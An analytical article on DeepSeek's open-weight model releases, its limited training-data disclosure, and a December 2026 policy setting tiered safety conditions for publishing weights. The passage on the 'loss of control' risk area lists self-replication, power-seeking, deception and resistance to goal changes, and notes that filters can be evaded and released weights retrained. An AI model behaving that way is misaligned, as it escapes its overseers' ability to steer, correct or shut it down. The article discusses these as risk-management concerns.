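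DeepSeek published the weights of each of these models, so it was not holding back the best language model it offered to customers. This is what Liang told investors it would do. The evidence is incomplete because nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect its servers to check that the hosted model and the download are identical. Even identical weights can behave differently if the settings differ. The vLLM project warns that when a user requests "high" reasoning effort, DeepSeek's API uses a setting of 75 out of 100, while the published code uses 50.

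Anyone may download V4.1-Flash, but it takes up about 511 gigabytes and needs at least 614 gigabytes of memory to run, according to vLLM. In practice that means a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips or something similar. The right to download the model therefore mostly benefits companies, universities and hosting services, and individuals benefit through them.

Those who can run the weights, though, can keep using a model after DeepSeek stops hosting it. Even if the company stops publishing new models, it cannot take back the copies people already have. In September DeepSeek said it would phase out V4-Pro and send all requests for it to V4.1-Flash from the 14th. Users objected, and the company agreed to keep V4-Pro available for the time being. If the model had been closed, they would have depended on DeepSeek changing its mind. Because V4-Pro's weights are available under the MIT License,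 they could have moved to another host or run the model themselves, even commercially.

The record is a weaker guide to future models. V4.1-Flash is the smallest member of a new family, and DeepSeek has said a V4.1-Pro is coming. No model in the table shows what DeepSeek would do if it had a clear lead. The company has now set safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

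### What DeepSeek keeps back

DeepSeek's releases under the MIT License grant the permissions that the open-source definition requires, but they do not meet its requirements for rebuilding the model, mainly because so little is public about the training data.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores DeepSeek on what it has disclosed. Each indicator covers a particular fact and earns one point if the public information meets a written standard, and zero otherwise. DeepSeek got four points on the first 15 indicators, which concern training data.

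Two of the four were for explaining which models had generated synthetic training data and why, and two for describing how and why DeepSeek filters its data. DeepSeek got nothing for its main public datasets, its suppliers of licensed data, or the pay and conditions of the people who write and label examples. It also got nothing for its web crawler, which collects web pages. Someone had asked on DeepSeek's GitHub page, where the company publishes code, for the crawler's name and received no answer.

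All-or-nothing scoring can be harsh. DeepSeek has said that the training data for V3's base model consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, but it scored zero for its collection methods because it did not say whether it had gathered the material itself or used existing collections. The two points for filtering were generous, because they rest on general statements that the company screens out material such as hate speech, pornography and spam, and nobody could reconstruct a dataset from those. Four out of 15 seems about right, if anything slightly high.

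The missing data also makes it hard to settle whether DeepSeek copied its rivals. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It said it had not deliberately included synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of V3's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot inspect the data to check, and DeepSeek has no easy way to prove it.

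DeepSeek has given little more detail about the training data for its newer models. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, but V4.1-Flash's model card describes that model's data only as a "multimodal corpus". According to DeepSeek's website, a small part of the data for later training stages may come from what users type, with identifying details removed, and users can opt out.

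V4.1-Flash comes with code for running the model, formatting its inputs and repeating one of its benchmark tests, but not the code used to train it. According to the model card, the final training stages followed a standard recipe and "all substantive changes" were in the data pipeline, which automatically generates large numbers of practice tasks for the model. The card explains the recipe but offers no download of the pipeline, so competitors can read how V4.1-Flash works but don't get the pipeline that improved it.

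DeepSeek explains its methods in more detail than most companies of its standing. The R1 paper describes four stages of training, one of which used roughly 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. In February 2025 DeepSeek also open-sourced several tools from its own clusters, including FlashMLA, which speeds up the attention design that cut DeepSeek's costs in 2024; DeepEP, which moves data between chips; and DualPipe, which schedules training so that chips spend less time idle. Capable competitors can build on the published methods, as Z.ai did when it used DeepSeek's attention designs in GLM-5.

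However, a competitor that borrows a method still has to supply its own data, so it ends up with a different model. Someone who wanted to rebuild V4.1-Flash, or to find out why it gives a certain answer, would need to know what data it was trained on. The stricter definition is meant to make this kind of work possible. DeepSeek's releases do not, so "open-weight" is the accurate term for all 16.

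DeepSeek has one good excuse for not publishing all its data: it says it obtains some under contracts with outside suppliers, so it may have no right to release it. But the stricter definition does not require the data itself, and a supplier's contract is very unlikely to prevent DeepSeek from naming its own web crawler.

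## The December 2026 conditions on releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website. In it the company set out in writing, for the first time, when it would not publish a model's weights. It also reaffirmed that it "adheres to" open weights (坚持开源权重路线) and said it aimed to manage the risks of releasing them while keeping the benefits.

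Guancha (观察者网, 2026) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* that the document had disappeared from the website by the next day. The report relied on copies that users had saved and gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may still follow the internal policy that the document summarised, or it may be revising the text. Until DeepSeek explains the removal, nobody outside the company can be sure that it stands by every condition described below.

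### Separate approval for weights

DeepSeek assesses the risks of its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately. It also approves them separately, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an unsigned trade report from ChinaTechNews, so permission to host a model does not include permission to publish its weights.

DeepSeek loses most of its control over a model once people have the weights. While it hosts the model, it can filter dangerous requests, change the filters when someone gets around them, or switch the model off. The filters, often called guardrails, run on DeepSeek's servers and are not part of the download. DeepSeek therefore tests every model it plans to open with the filters turned off. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI published an evaluation of V4-Pro commissioned by DeepSeek. According to ChinaTechNews, it found one kind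 of unsafe behaviour much more often without the filters than with them.

The tests cover four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks:** the model could help someone carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** it could make such weapons easier to develop or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions.
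- **Loss of control:** people could no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model. Zhao Pengchao (赵鹏超, 2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in its goals among the behaviours that DeepSeek includes here.

In each area, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to is a different case from one that shows that tendency.

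A model's tendency to behave well offers little protection once its weights are released, though, because anyone who has them can retrain it to behave differently. Its capabilities should therefore count for more in deciding whether to release the weights than in deciding whether to host the model.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models available only through a controlled service. It gives the model a separate tier in each risk area and ignores its overall ranking.

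A model is in L1 if it is weaker in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may host an L1 model and publish the weights after its ordinary safety assessment.

L2 covers models that match or beat the strongest open-weight model but remain below the frontier group. For these models, DeepSeek must carry out a "red-line analysis", which estimates how close the remaining risk is to a level the company considers unacceptable. Cheng Qian (程茜, 2026) lists three more conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！*. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after release. It must complete the tests without filters and consider releasing the model in stages. Its ethics committee must also explicitly approve the release.

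An L3 rating means the model matches or beats the frontier group. DeepSeek may then publish the weights only if the red-line analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has recorded that margin internally. A single L3 rating triggers this rule, because DeepSeek cannot release a model's biology capabilities while withholding its hacking capabilities.

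The five red lines across the four areas draw on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each red line depends on where the model is deployed, who might misuse it, and what it would enable them to do.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

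### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model that is better at cyber tasks than every open-weight model but worse than the best closed models. In the other three areas, it is weaker than the best open-weight model. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a greater ability to cause harm.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek's new model | Strongest closed model | Tier |
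|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 68 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 55 | 48 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 62 | 57 | 78 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 45 | 70 | L1 |

The next steps depend on the model's cyber score. DeepSeek has to analyse the model against its red line for cyberattacks, apply safeguards and get the committee's approval before it can publish the weights.

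Suppose a rival releases an open-weight model that scores 72 on cyber tasks while the committee is still deliberating. DeepSeek's 68 is no longer the best open result, so its model drops to L1 in every area. DeepSeek can then publish the weights after the ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis or a vote, even though its model has not changed. If the rival had also scored 68, DeepSeek's model would have stayed in L2, because a tie counts as matching.

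The tier can also rise. If DeepSeek raised the model's cyber score to 81 with further training, the model would pass the closed frontier and enter L3. It would fall back to L2 if a closed laboratory then released a model that scored 90, or to L1 if someone released an open-weight model that scored 85.

This makes sense if the question is how much harm a release would add. Attackers who can already download a model that scores 72 gain little from one that scores 68. DeepSeek says it will record this added risk for each type of harm, along with severity, likelihood, uncertainty and cumulative risk.

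But the comparison also lets the least careful developer set the standard. If the rival's model was too dangerous to publish, DeepSeek's slightly weaker model might be too, yet that model would skip the red-line analysis. The ordinary assessment or the record of cumulative risk could still catch the problem, but only if DeepSeek looked for it.

Careful rivals have the opposite effect. Alibaba and Tencent recently said they would reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to make open releases safer, according to Guancha. If they do, the strongest open model will be weaker at cyber tasks than it otherwise would be, and more of DeepSeek's models will fall in L2.

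L2 may well become the usual tier for DeepSeek's biggest releases, since the company often claims to have the best open model in some field. L3 looks further away, at least for cyberattacks, where Epoch AI estimates that the best open models still clearly trail closed ones. But DeepSeek rates each area separately, so it could reach L3 in one years before it catches up overall.

### A limit on Liang's promise

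Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not go closed-source, and he reportedly told investors in May 2026 that its strongest models would "most likely" be open. That promise matters most if DeepSeek builds a model as good as the best closed ones, which is also when DeepSeek is most likely to withhold the weights under the policy. Only then would releasing them give away capabilities that few companies can sell and nobody can download elsewhere.

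There is a good safety case for that, because DeepSeek cannot recall weights if it later discovers that they make some kind of attack much easier. So it makes sense to demand more evidence before publishing them, and to demand the most when no comparable model is available without filters. Releasing the weights is still dangerous when an equally capable closed model exists, because the closed model's owner can block requests and ban users.

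The case for releasing even very capable models also rests partly on safety. DeepSeek argues that outside researchers can examine an open model's behaviour, defenders can run and adapt it on their own systems, and society depends less on any one provider. These benefits probably grow with the model's ability, as the dangers do. A hospital defending its network, for example, would rather have the best model than last year's. The main question is whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same weights, and the answer may differ between areas. Defenders can use a strong cyber model to find and fix flaws in their own software, but it is harder to see how public access to a model that helps with biological weapons would protect anyone as quickly.

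The policy allows for that difference because L3 does not automatically block a release. DeepSeek could open a frontier model if it found the risk still well short of the red line. The detailed procedure, and the written commitment to open weights at the top of it, suggest that DeepSeek is not just looking for an excuse to close its best models.

A suspicious reading is that DeepSeek has prepared a respectable way to stop publishing weights once releasing them becomes expensive. Customers pay for the same abilities that put a model in L3, such as finding flaws in software and working for long periods without help. DeepSeek can still host a model whose weights it withholds, so a safety decision could leave it as the only seller of its best product. Shareholders might welcome that after a listing.

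The new rules allow DeepSeek to host such a model while releasing only weaker ones, but doing so would break Liang's reported assurance to investors. He may have meant only that DeepSeek would not hold models back for commercial reasons, though he did not state that limit.

The text fits the safety reading better, mainly because the final decision at L3 depends on the danger and not on the model's commercial value. But even if DeepSeek wrote the policy sincerely, the people applying it may find a risk easier to believe in when publishing would also cost the company money. Outsiders would learn more from DeepSeek's behaviour than from the policy's wording. The safety explanation would be more credible if DeepSeek withheld a model on safety grounds and then published the weights once rivals had released the weights of a stronger one. Safety would not explain keeping the weights closed after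 the tier had fallen to L1.

### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

DeepSeek leaves itself a lot of discretion. It relies on expert judgment and sets no fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. In the worked example, 68 was clearly more than 60, but real tests often disagree, and DeepSeek would have to decide which ones count and how large a safety margin is enough. Fixed limits also have problems, since tests of AI models go out of date quickly and a model can score well on one without being dangerous in practice. Still, a company that had named a number in advance would find it harder to change it later.

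The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts, but all its regular members work for the company, and some are responsible for the products whose release they judge. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. That should make the test results more trustworthy, but Liang presumably has the final say over who sits on the committee.

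Outsiders will get some evidence from the model card, the description that DeepSeek publishes with each model. Under the policy, DeepSeek must use every card to confirm that it has evaluated the model, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including those of any outside tests), and give its reasons for the release.

That would be more than the company used to disclose. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks but had not revealed when it took place or what it covered.

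But DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, the most important record at L3. The card has to justify releasing a model, but none of the press accounts mentions a duty to explain why DeepSeek has withheld the weights of a model it hosts. Outsiders may therefore learn least about the decisions that would most test Liang's promise.

The licence terms are also unclear. Cheng reports that DeepSeek's safeguards for open releases include licence and acceptable-use terms covering the harms in the policy, but the MIT License has no such terms. Either they apply only to people who use DeepSeek's own services, and don't cover downloaded models, or DeepSeek plans to bring back restrictions like those in its earlier licence. Such restrictions might deter a law-abiding company but would be unlikely to stop a criminal.

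Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep voluntary safety commitments when these conflict with profit. If DeepSeek is competing for users and recruits, it may be tempted to rate a model too low so that it can publish quickly, or too high if it has a valuable lead. The first real test could come soon, with the planned V4.1-Pro.

### What governments could change

The government could still restrict a release that the committee approves. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed rules on sharing frontier models abroad. Open weights are an awkward case for such rules because anyone abroad can download them as soon as they are public. If the final rules covered open weights, Liang could need the state's permission to publish a model even if he found it safe enough. If they exempted open-source releases, DeepSeek would have another reason to keep publishing.

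The US government has less power over what DeepSeek publishes. A Department of Homeland Security procurement order can affect what the department and its suppliers buy, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from posting weights online. The order could still make the weights less useful to American businesses that sell to the government, and so weaken the community of outside developers that Liang hoped openness would attract.
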